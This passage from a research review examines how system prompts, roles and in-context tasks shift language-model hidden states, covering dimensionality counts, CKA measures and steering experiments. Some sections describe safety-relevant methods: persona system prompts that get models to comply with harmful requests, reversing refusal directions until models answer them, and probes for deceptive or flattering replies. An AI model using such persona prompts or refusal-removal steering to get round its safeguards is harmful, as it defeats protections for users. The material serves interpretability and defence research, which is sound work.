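where $n_r$ is the number of prompts for relation *r*, $\bar{h}_r$ and $\bar{y}_r$ are its average state and average answer vector, and $C_r$ is the covariance between states and answers within it. The first sum concerns the tasks and has a rank of at most 34. If 34 directions can't reach 98%, the second sum must hold more than 2% of the total. That sum describes how the state for "Paris" differs from the state for "Lima", although both prompts ask for a capital.

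In a follow-up experiment with only two tasks, Tang and colleagues had the model translate English words into French or Spanish, with the examples alone showing which language to use. The averages for two tasks differ along exactly one direction, yet the method gave 92 dimensions. Most of these presumably concern which word to write. This would also explain why the count hardly changes with the number of examples, since adding examples doesn't change the number of possible answers.

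The different cut-offs also make it hard to compare these figures with the 4 to 19 components that explain 70% of the variance in role vectors. A 98% threshold usually gives a much higher count than a 70% one (22 instead of 3 in the invented spectrum). But Tang and colleagues apply the threshold to the squared singular values of *C*, which gives less weight to small components. If *H* and *Y* were the same centred matrix, the singular values of *C* would be the variances. Squaring the variances in the invented spectrum puts 98.4% of the total in the first three components, so this rule would also give 3. The net effect on the real data is hard to guess, and there is no simple way to convert 71 into a number comparable with the role counts.

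The choice of layer adds to the difficulty. Lu and colleagues used the middle layer, while layer 30 is close to the output, where the state has to specify an answer. Yan and colleagues could no longer cleanly separate task and token effects in the last layers of one of their small models, where the interaction between the two made up about half of the variance between groups.

Even so, the subspace contains real information about the task. Tang and colleagues presented five relations in three prompt formats and subtracted the hidden state for the same query without examples. They then measured how well the resulting shift vectors clustered with the silhouette score, which is 1 for tight, well-separated groups and around 0 for groups that overlap:

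| Part of the hidden state | Grouped by relation | Grouped by format |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.112 | 0.129 |
| Inside the subspace | 0.411 | −0.007 |
| Outside the subspace | 0.022 | 0.173 |

Inside the subspace, prompts for the same relation cluster together regardless of format. If these shift vectors were averaged by relation, they would be much more like role vectors than the rows of *H* are, and their spectrum over all 34 relations would be worth computing.

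### When the number of parameters is known

Nobody knows how many dimensions to expect for natural tasks, but linear regression provides a case with a known answer. In the usual set-up, a small transformer sees input-output pairs with $y_i = w^{\top}x_i$ and has to predict the output for a new input. The *d* weights in *w* change from prompt to prompt. If the model stored these weights linearly in a task vector $\theta = Aw$, where *A* is a fixed matrix of rank *d*, then independent weights would make the task vectors vary along *d* directions.

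For a simplified transformer, theory supports this expectation. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, studied a single layer of linear attention, which omits the usual softmax step. Its prediction for a new input *x* is

$$\hat{y} = v\,x^{\top}QK^{\top}c, \qquad c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i x_i$$

where *v*, *Q* and *K* come from the trained weights. The examples affect the prediction only through *c*, which has *d* numbers. When the inputs are independent with variance 1, *c* approaches *w* as the number of examples grows, so contexts for different tasks differ along as many directions as the tasks do. If the training tasks cover only some of the *d* directions, the trained model can handle new tasks within the span of those directions but not beyond it. The number of usable directions then depends on the training tasks rather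 than on the length of *w*.

Results from full transformers are less clear. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained a three-layer model on regression with six weights. Inserting its task vector into a prompt without examples gave a squared error of about 0.25, compared with 1.2 for random guessing, so one vector carried much of the task. However, the encoding was noisy, and deeper models appeared to spread it over several layers, so a count at one layer could miss part of it. The published principal component plot shows only three sets of weights, and Yan and colleagues also used three sets for their six-weight model. Confirming six directions would take at least seven tasks, and preferably fifty or more.

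The best tests of whether the number of dimensions matches the number of task parameters use even simpler tasks. In *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models*, Hong, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer models, averaged an attention output over 200 sequences per task, and ran PCA on the task averages. When the task was to add a fixed number *k*, PC1 held more than 99.9% of the variance, whether there were 4, 8 or 16 values of *k*. The averages therefore varied almost entirely along one direction, matching the task's single parameter, although 16 averages could have spanned up to 15 dimensions.

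When the task was to continue a path around a circle, only the radius defined it. The first two components held 94 to 97% of the variance among the task vectors for 24 radii. These vectors lie along a curve in order of radius, so one parameter takes up two components. Paths around rectangles have two parameters, the side lengths, and their task vectors form a two-dimensional surface. If roles behave similarly, four components don't imply four separate attributes, because one attribute with a curved representation could account for two of them.

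All these counts describe tasks like those the model saw in training. Yan and colleagues also trained models on three common tasks and a varying number of rare ones, then tested them on new tasks. With few rare tasks in training, the states for new tasks lay mostly in the plane of the three common ones. With many, the states moved almost entirely outside that plane, and the models handled new tasks better. Random directions would also lie mostly outside the plane, but removing the directions the new tasks used destroyed most of the models' ability to learn such tasks from examples, while removing random ones had little effect. A fixed list of tasks may therefore miss the directions a model uses for unfamiliar tasks, and the same could be true of lists of roles.

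### What a rank-one update does and doesn't limit

Some theoretical work seems to promise a much stronger result, that any context amounts to a change of rank one. *Learning without training* (2025) considers the step after attention, in which a layer multiplies the attention output by a weight matrix *W*. Let *a* be the attention output for the query token without the context and $a + \delta$ the output with it. The layer would compute the same product without the context if its weights changed by

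$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a\rVert^{2}}$$

because $(W + \Delta W)a = Wa + W\delta$. This matrix is the product of one column and one row, so its rank is one, and the paper shows that it is the smallest change that works. In layers with skip connections, which add the input back to the output, the equivalence also needs a separate vector update.

The rank is one because the new weights only have to give the right output for a single vector. Another context would have its own $\delta$, and the formula doesn't restrict how the different $\delta$ relate. The $\delta$ for 275 role prompts could all lie along one line or span 275 directions. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the theory to other token positions, each with its own rank-one update, so even a single context may involve many directions across its tokens. The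 theory is therefore compatible with any of the counts for roles.

### How many layers different system prompts change

The broadest evidence on ordinary system prompts comes from Usama and Chang's *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026). They compared hidden states with and without a system prompt in 17 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, using 100 questions and 20 system prompts in five categories.

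Their main measure is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. For one question at one layer, let *X* hold the hidden states without the system prompt and *Y* the states with it, with one row per token. After subtracting the average row from each matrix,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^{2}}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. One way to understand this is to make a table of the inner products between every pair of tokens without the system prompt, and another with it. CKA is the cosine between the two tables. It equals 1 when the tokens keep the same arrangement relative to one another.

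Usama and Chang average the score over the 100 questions and count a layer as changed if the average is below 0.95. Splitting the data in half under identical prompts gives scores of 0.997 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.003, so the cut-off is about 16 standard deviations below what noise would produce. (The paper says 300, which doesn't fit its own numbers.) For the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters, the average shares of changed layers are:

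| Category | Example | Layers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | a grumpy old man who hates technology | 50.3% |
| Format | only bullet points, never paragraphs | 44.5% |
| Domain | a lawyer specializing in US constitutional law | 26.2% |
| Safety | refuse requests related to violence or hacking | 7.3% |
| Minimal | "You are an AI." | 4.9% |

The difference between safety and minimal prompts is not statistically significant. Prompt length doesn't explain the ranking, since the safety prompts are slightly longer on average than the persona prompts.

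The categories overlap. All four domain prompts assign a profession, so they are role instructions too, and the persona prompts include a Python programmer who must write only code and an actor who must answer in iambic pentameter. These two prompts have the highest scores in their category, at 54.5% and 61.2%, while the kindergarten teacher prompt scores 36.2%. The ranking may therefore reflect how unusual a style the prompt demands more than whether it names a character.

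The share of changed layers also depends on the model:

| Model | Layers changed | Number of layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 3.6% | 1 of 28 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 13.9% | 5 of 36 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17.9% | 5 of 28 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 18.8% | 9 of 48 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 19.4% | about 12 of 64 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 20.1% | about 16 of 80 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.7% | 10 of 28 |
| Nemotron Nano 8B (based on Llama 3.1) | 59.4% | 19 of 32 |
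| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.2% | about 51 of 80 |

Usama and Chang describe the Qwen trend as levelling off above 14 billion parameters and the Llama trend as still rising. Layer counts calculated from the published shares give some reason for caution. The share of changed layers rises from Qwen's 3B model to its 7B model only because the 7B model has fewer layers, and the number of changed layers keeps growing where the share is flat. The three Llama models differ in version and post-training as well as size. In Gemma 2, the share is nearly the same at 2 and 9 billion parameters.

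The gap between prompt categories persists in the largest models. Persona prompts change 81.5% of layers in Llama 3.1 70B and 33.0% in Qwen 2.5 72B, while safety prompts change 9.1% and 5.1%.

### Why these percentages don't count directions

A prompt could change every layer along a single direction, or change one layer along fifty. The share of changed layers measures how far a prompt's influence extends through the network, and even at one layer, CKA doesn't track the number of directions. Suppose that the tokens of a question vary equally along two directions, with one unit of variance in each, and that a system prompt makes one of these changes:

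| Change | Directions in the change | CKA | Counted as changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same vector added to every token | 1 | 1.00 | no |
| The whole cloud rotated into two new directions | 2 | 1.00 | no |
| One unit of unrelated variance along one new direction | 1 | 0.82 | yes |
| The same variance spread evenly over ten new directions | 10 | 0.98 | no |

For a fixed amount of added variance, the change lowers the score more when that variance is concentrated in one direction than when it is spread across many. A low score therefore doesn't show that a prompt uses many directions.

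Usama and Chang also measure the rank of the change directly, by computing an entropy rank from its singular values at the middle layer. Prompts that change more layers tend to have a lower rank, with correlations of −0.59 to −0.79, but the relationship disappears after controlling for the size of the change. This rank describes how one prompt's effect varies over the tokens of a question, not how many directions separate one prompt from another.

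The first row of the table is the most important for safety prompts. If a prompt adds the same vector *u* to every token, then $Y = X + \mathbf{1}u^{\top}$, and subtracting the average row removes *u*, so the score stays at 1 however large *u* is. Steering often adds one vector in this way, so it could change a model's behaviour drastically without changing the score at the layer where the vector is added, although the score might change at later layers.

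A low figure for safety prompts is therefore compatible with a large uniform shift, and there is some evidence of a consistent shift. Usama and Chang trained a linear classifier to identify a prompt's category from the difference between the hidden states with and without the prompt. Its accuracy averaged 97.8% and was above 85% at every layer of the 14 smaller models, where guessing would give about 21%. They conclude that models register safety instructions without reorganizing their computation. But the classifier could also be detecting a shift that CKA can't detect. If the same 19 prompts appeared in both training and test data, it may also have learned to recognize individual prompts instead of categories.

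The same limitation affects Usama and Chang's comparison of safety prompts with the opposite instruction, "You have no restrictions". The two produce almost identical CKA profiles across layers (average correlation 0.997), which Usama and Chang interpret as evidence that both use identical pathways. However, prompts that push the hidden states in opposite directions could have the same profile, because CKA measures how much the arrangement of the tokens changes, not which way the states move.

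To compare the dimensionality of different kinds of instruction, one would average each prompt's shift over the same questions and compute a centred spectrum for each kind. This would fully count a shift that is uniform across tokens. Each kind would need the same number of prompts, and far more than the four that Usama and Chang used. The nearest existing comparison is the fixed-text test in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, where persona prompts were hardly more concentrated than style prompts.

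## Can a few directions reproduce what a prompt does to behaviour?

A spectrum shows how far prompts move the hidden state along each direction, but not how those movements affect the reply. Researchers can test this by giving a model only the part of a prompt's shift that lies along the leading directions and measuring how much of the prompted behaviour appears.

### Variance and influence

Suppose that one feature of a reply, such as its formality, depends linearly on the position along each principal component. If the sensitivity $s_j$ is the change in the feature per unit of movement along component *j*, the variance of the feature is

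$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{output}) = \sum_j s_j^2\,\lambda_j$$

There are no cross terms because principal components are uncorrelated. Two invented directions show how far variance and influence can diverge:

| Direction | Variance | Share of variance | Sensitivity | Output variance | Share of output variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 90% | 0.1 | 0.09 | 8% |
| B | 1 | 10% | 1 | 1 | 92% |

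An analyst who kept enough components to explain 90% of the variance would keep A and drop B, losing nearly everything that affects the output.

*Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) expresses the same idea with the formula importance = variance × sensitivity, which matches the equation above if sensitivity means the squared response. After the third block of GPT-2, 2 of 768 dimensions hold 90% of the variance, but keeping only the high-variance directions ruins the model's predictions. The paper explains this by arguing that importance is spread broadly because sensitivity is about equal in all dimensions. But under its formula, equal sensitivity would make importance as concentrated as variance.

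A likelier explanation is that moving the hidden state along the high-variance directions affects the output unusually little. In *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026), moving it along the eight directions with the most variance changed the output by 0.12, compared with 0.56 for eight random directions. One or two directions account for most of the variance in GPT-2's final layer, yet reducing that layer to its 32 leading directions raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 29.3 to 269. Models of up to 7 billion parameters needed 70 to 90% of their width to stay within 5% of normal performance.

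These results concern individual tokens of ordinary text, where the leading directions are often massive activations with little connection to meaning. The leading components of role vectors separate roles such as ghost and consultant, so they are more likely to affect the reply. The results show that a direction's share of the variance can differ greatly from its influence on the output, but they don't measure that difference for roles.

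Sensitivity also changes with context. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) treats the effect of a direction as a product of three factors: how sensitive the output is to movement along it, how easily the concept can come up in the context, and how well the direction matches the concept's representation in that context. Across 50 concepts and four model families, low sensitivity cut the effect by 84%, and a context where the concept could not easily come up cut it by 95%. A poor match could reverse the effect and suppress the concept. The effective directions form a low-dimensional subspace in each context, but the subspace differs between contexts, so a direction that works on one set of questions may fail on another.

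### Which output counts

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, found a similar imbalance inside a single steering vector. They built vectors from multiple-choice prompts about whether a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in a social situation, with A, B and C standing for those three labels. Then they reassigned the letters. In one arrangement, the vector still raised the old target letter's score relative to the old source letter's by 3.00, but the target label's score relative to the source label's fell by 0.33, so the vector was mostly pushing the model towards a letter rather than a judgement about social norms.

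To locate this effect, Gao and colleagues computed the directions to which the letters' scores were most sensitive and kept between 2 and 16 of them. The part of the vector along these directions had only 15.4% of the vector's squared length but produced 96.3% of the effect. A random 16-dimensional subspace would contain less than 0.5% of the squared length.

So a few directions can account for nearly all of a measured effect, though here the effect was an artefact of the answer format. A persona questionnaire with lettered answers could make a few directions look sufficient for the same reason, so open-ended replies are the safer measure.

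### The truncation test

A direct test for role prompts would run as follows:

1. Compute shift vectors for a few hundred prompts on the same questions, leaving out the prompt under test. Find their mean $\bar{v}$ and their principal components. Leaving out the tested prompt matters because *n* prompts always lie exactly within *n* − 1 components.
2. Take the tested prompt's shift $v_r$ and keep only the part of its deviation from the mean that lies along the first *k* components, which form the columns of $U_k$:

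$$v_r^{(k)} = \bar{v} + U_k U_k^{\top}(v_r - \bar{v})$$

3. Run the model on new questions without the prompt, and add $v_r^{(k)}$ to its hidden states at the layer and token positions where the shift applies.
4. Score the replies, and calculate how much of the prompt's effect has returned:

$$R_k = \frac{B_k - B_{\text{none}}}{B_{\text{prompt}} - B_{\text{none}}}$$

Here $B_k$ is the score with the truncated shift, and the other two are the scores without the prompt and with it.

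5. Repeat for *k* = 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to the full shift, and plot $R_k$ against *k*.
6. Repeat with random subspaces of the same size.

The point at *k* = 0 shows the effect of the shift common to all prompts on its own. In the invented example, a role one standard deviation above the mean on both A and B moves the output by 0.3 along A and by 1 along B. The first component, A, therefore recovers only 23% of the role's own effect, even though it has 90% of the variance.

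A random subspace of 8 dimensions in 4,096 keeps on average only 0.2% of a vector's squared length, so the random control would fail simply because it adds almost nothing. Scaling the random part up to the length of the real part would correct this. A second useful control is to insert only everything outside the first *k* components.

No published study appears to have run this test on role vectors or system prompts. The closest experiments differ in the kind of prompt, how the directions are chosen, or the intervention.

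### Examples of a task

Tang and colleagues came closest, using in-context tasks in Llama-3-8B. They corrupted the examples in a prompt, for instance by shuffling the answers, and then copied in part of the layer 30 hidden state from a run with intact examples. They copied only the part within a subspace of about 70 dimensions, which they had estimated from 34 factual relations.

| Copied from the intact run | Accuracy | Share of the gap recovered |
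|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.0% | 0% |
| The 73-dimensional subspace | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| The other 4,023 dimensions | 40.0% | 0% |
| The whole hidden state | 65.5% | 98.1% |

With intact examples, accuracy was 66.0%, so less than 2% of the dimensions recovered most of the benefit of the examples. In a second experiment, Tang and colleagues inserted the state for a different relation, and the model switched to that relation's answer in 58.8% of cases. The rate was 2.3% with a random subspace of equal size, 3.3% with one estimated from an unrelated task, and 2.5% with no intervention.

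The result is weaker evidence for the leading components of a spectrum than it looks, because the researchers chose the subspace for its association with the correct answers, not for its variance. That choice also made it almost inevitable that the remaining dimensions would fail. Because the intact and spoiled prompts ask the same question, the copied part may contain the answer itself, such as "Paris", as much as the task of naming a capital. The random subspace is also a weak control, since it would transfer only about 1.8% of the squared difference between the two states. The subspace from an unrelated task is probably a fairer comparison.

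### Instructions about what to report

*Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (Cheng and Kriegeskorte, 2026) tested instructions directly, but varied the kind of transformation rather than the number of directions. The researchers gave three language models and three vision-language models the same inputs under two prompts, such as "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?" For each pair of prompts, they fitted maps from the last input token's hidden state under the first prompt to its hidden state under the second. The simplest map adds the same vector to every state. The next ones also rotate and stretch the set of states, an affine map allows any linear transformation plus a shift, and the most flexible map is a small neural network.

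They then ran the model on new material with the first prompt, replaced its hidden state at one layer with the mapped version, and let the model continue from there. Adding one vector accounted for the largest share of the change in hidden states and moved behaviour substantially towards the second prompt. Each more flexible map improved behaviour further. The affine map was the first to come close to reproducing the second prompt's arrangement of the material, in which stories with the same emotion are close together.

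A plain shift can't produce that arrangement, because moving every story by the same vector leaves the distances between stories unchanged. The truncation test only adds a plain shift, so $R_k$ may level off well below 1 even with all the components included. This might be less of a problem for roles than for questions about topic and emotion, since a pirate instruction changes the manner of every reply in a similar way, but that is a guess. Cheng and Kriegeskorte also inserted the true hidden state from the second prompt, which gives a useful reference point. Doing the same for roles would show how much of the loss comes from using one layer and how much comes from using few directions.

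### A sweep over rank for harmful traits

Chia, Wong and Pan (2026), in *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction*, varied the number of directions. They wanted to build models that respond badly to people in a mental health crisis, to develop protections against such behaviour. Steering with up to eight harmful traits at once made replies incoherent. To limit this, they projected each trait vector onto the leading directions of the model's hidden states for 500 prompts, some about the traits and some general. They tried 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 directions, as well as the full vector.

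They then picked two settings per model, one favouring strong traits and one favouring coherent replies:

| Model | Directions, strong traits | Directions, coherent replies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 64 | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128 | 256 |
| Qwen3-14B | 128 | 256 |

Every chosen setting uses at least 32 directions, but this doesn't show that traits need that many. The directions come from varied prompts rather than from a set of trait vectors, so the first few probably reflect topic or format, and the later ones are needed to represent a trait vector. Chia and colleagues also chose the settings to balance two goals rather than to find the smallest sufficient number of directions.

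*Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) derives a low-rank subspace from vectors for the Big Five personality traits and projects its steering vectors onto it. Three components hold over 90% of the variance among the trait vectors. But five vectors span at most four directions after centring, and even if the variance were split equally among those four, three would hold 75% of it. Successful steering in this subspace is weak evidence that a few directions could reproduce the effects of a few hundred roles.

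### Steering along the Assistant Axis and PC1

The causal evidence for roles themselves comes from single directions. Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles near the assistant end of their axis, where models usually still identify as AIs. They combined four system prompts per role with five introspective questions, such as "What is your name?", and steered the model away from the default assistant. A judge model classified the speaker in each reply.

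Steering made all three models more likely to drop their AI identity. Qwen tended to invent a human life, including a birthplace of São Paulo when it played an economist. Gemma more often adopted nonhuman characters, and Llama adopted human and nonhuman characters about equally often. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose.

Steering along PC1 had similar effects, except that Qwen invented human experiences more often and spoke mystically less often. The two directions are fairly close, so some similarity is unsurprising. Both experiments keep the role prompt, such as "economist", and the added vector changes how fully the model adopts that role.

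The difference between the directions shows up more clearly in a test of safety. Lu and colleagues used 1,100 combinations of a harmful request and a system prompt that assigns a persona likely to comply. Without intervention, these produced harmful replies in 65.3 to 88.5% of cases, depending on the model. The researchers then limited the hidden state's position along the Assistant Axis, a method they call activation capping:

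$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

where *v* is the axis scaled to length one and $\tau$ is a threshold. If the hidden state has moved further than $\tau$ from the assistant end, the formula brings it back to $\tau$, and otherwise it does nothing. The best threshold was the 25th percentile of positions in the role-play data, which is about where the average default reply lies. The method needed several layers at once: 8 of 64 in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama.

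Capping reduced the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Given the starting rates above, more than a quarter of the attempts still succeeded. Capping along PC1 reduced harmful replies less in both models. Lu and colleagues ran the PC1 version with different software, which lowered benchmark scores by 2 to 3%, so small differences in capability between the two versions mean little. PC1's weaker protection is still a reason not to choose directions by variance alone, since PC1 leaves out whatever all the roles have in common, which the contrast vector includes.

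### Pushing on social scale

Qin and colleagues steered with their Granularity Axis by adding it at layer 18 to every generated token, with a coefficient of 4 or −4. They used 12 prompts that invite local answers and 40 generic questions about social policy. A judge model scored how large a social scale each answer adopted, from 1 to 5.

| Model | Prompts | Coefficient −4 | No steering | Coefficient 4 |
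|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | local | 1.58 | 2.00 | 3.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | generic | 3.13 | 4.53 | 4.90 |
| Qwen3-8B | local | 2.00 | 2.17 | 2.67 |
| Qwen3-8B | generic | 4.82 | 4.90 | 4.98 |

Llama moved clearly in the intended direction on both sets, while Qwen moved only slightly. Random directions and the Assistant Axis did not reproduce the shifts. Three annotators who didn't know the steering coefficients picked the positively steered answer as larger in scale in 86 to 90% of judgements for Llama and 64 to 75% for Qwen.

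Steering one way along the axis, towards local answers, degraded 42.5% of Llama's outputs on the generic questions. The other 23 of 40 answers have a mean of 3.00, so the shift isn't just a side effect of broken text. The degradation is likely due to the size of the push. Under the published formula, a coefficient of 4 adds four times the difference between the average high-level role and the average low-level role, which is far more than a typical role prompt adds along this axis. The truncation test would add a shift of natural size, and a single direction might then have considerably less effect.

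There is no score on the same questions for a model given only a role prompt, such as central bank governor. We therefore can't say what fraction of a prompt's effect the axis recovers, even though it accounts for a large share of the variance among the roles.

### Reading behaviour from three components

A few components might be enough to detect a behaviour even if they can't produce it. Mahadik and Skapars trained linear classifiers, or probes, to recognize deceptive and flattering replies in ten datasets. Some probes used the full hidden state, and others used only its position along the first three components of their persona vectors. When trained on one dataset and tested on another, the three-component probes did better on most pairs, with the largest gains where the full-state probes transferred badly. The three-component probes sometimes did worse when the training and test data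 came from the same dataset.

Part of this gain could have nothing to do with personas. The training sets contain only 84 to 599 examples, so a probe with thousands of inputs can easily overfit, and any reduction to three informative inputs would limit that. The comparison therefore depends on the controls, a random subspace and the leading components of the dataset itself. But the appendix describes the random subspace as one-dimensional, so it doesn't match the three persona components. Comparing against many random three-dimensional subspaces would be a better test.

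### Removing one persona, direction by direction

Malik and ElSherief worked in the opposite way, by taking directions out. Each round of their method, iterative nullspace projection, removes the direction *w* that a linear classifier uses to detect an instruction:

$$h \leftarrow h - \frac{\langle h, w\rangle}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

Removing one persona took 18 to 36 rounds, depending on the persona and the model.

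These numbers probably overstate how many directions a persona occupies. The difference between the average states with and without the instruction is a single direction. Removing it makes the two averages equal, and a linear classifier can then learn nothing useful from the training data. The iterative method needs many rounds because its classifiers find other directions that also separate the groups. After the last round, 12 to 25% of the length of that difference remained in Llama. Non-linear classifiers could still identify the persona with 63 to 79% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

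For an instruction to use emoji, Malik and ElSherief amplified the component of the hidden state along the first direction, then along the first two, and so on. Replies averaged 9.5 emoji with the first direction alone, about 70% of the 13.5 reached after the last direction was added. Later directions mostly added more emoji to the same replies.

Refusal was less concentrated in a few directions. For an instruction to refuse, the researchers reversed the component along a growing set of up to 22 directions and noted when the model first answered each of 170 harmful requests. Reversing the first few directions was often enough for requests about fraud or hacking, while requests about physical harm or harassment took more. This is the nearest thing to a curve of behaviour against number of directions for an instruction, but the directions are ordered by how well they reveal the instruction,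 not by variance.

Comparing the multi-direction method with steering along one difference vector doesn't show how many directions work best. In Llama, the multi-direction method changed emoji use far more, but the single vector suppressed capital letters, Chinese and refusal more strongly. The methods also change the hidden state differently, since the multi-direction method multiplies what is already there and the single-vector method adds a fixed amount.

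### One axis or the tail?

A single axis is easiest to justify when the goal is to keep a model near its default. That requires only one measurement and one correction, and capping along the Assistant Axis prevented many harmful replies with little downside. Researchers can also estimate the leading direction more precisely than later ones.

But distance from the assistant only roughly predicts what a character will do. Lu and colleagues had models answer ten questions in each of 275 roles, then followed each of the 2,750 one-turn openings with 440 harmful requests. The position along the axis after the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful replies at 0.39 to 0.52, depending on the model, so it accounted for 15 to 27% of the variation in that rate. An angel and a demon lie at similar distances from the assistant, but the demon complied with harmful requests more often, so the difference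 between them must lie along other directions.

It is not known whether those directions are among the first few components or among the much later ones. A threshold count describes the whole set of roles, so most of an unusual role's shift could lie outside the leading components. For example, keeping only the leading components of a pirate role's shift might make the model theatrical but not recognizably a pirate.

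The truncation test could use the same replies to measure how often the model stops speaking as the assistant and how often a judge, shown only the reply, can pick the right role from the full list. The first score might recover with one component while the second needs dozens. In that case, a short list of directions could be enough for a monitor, but not for a vector meant to replace a role prompt.
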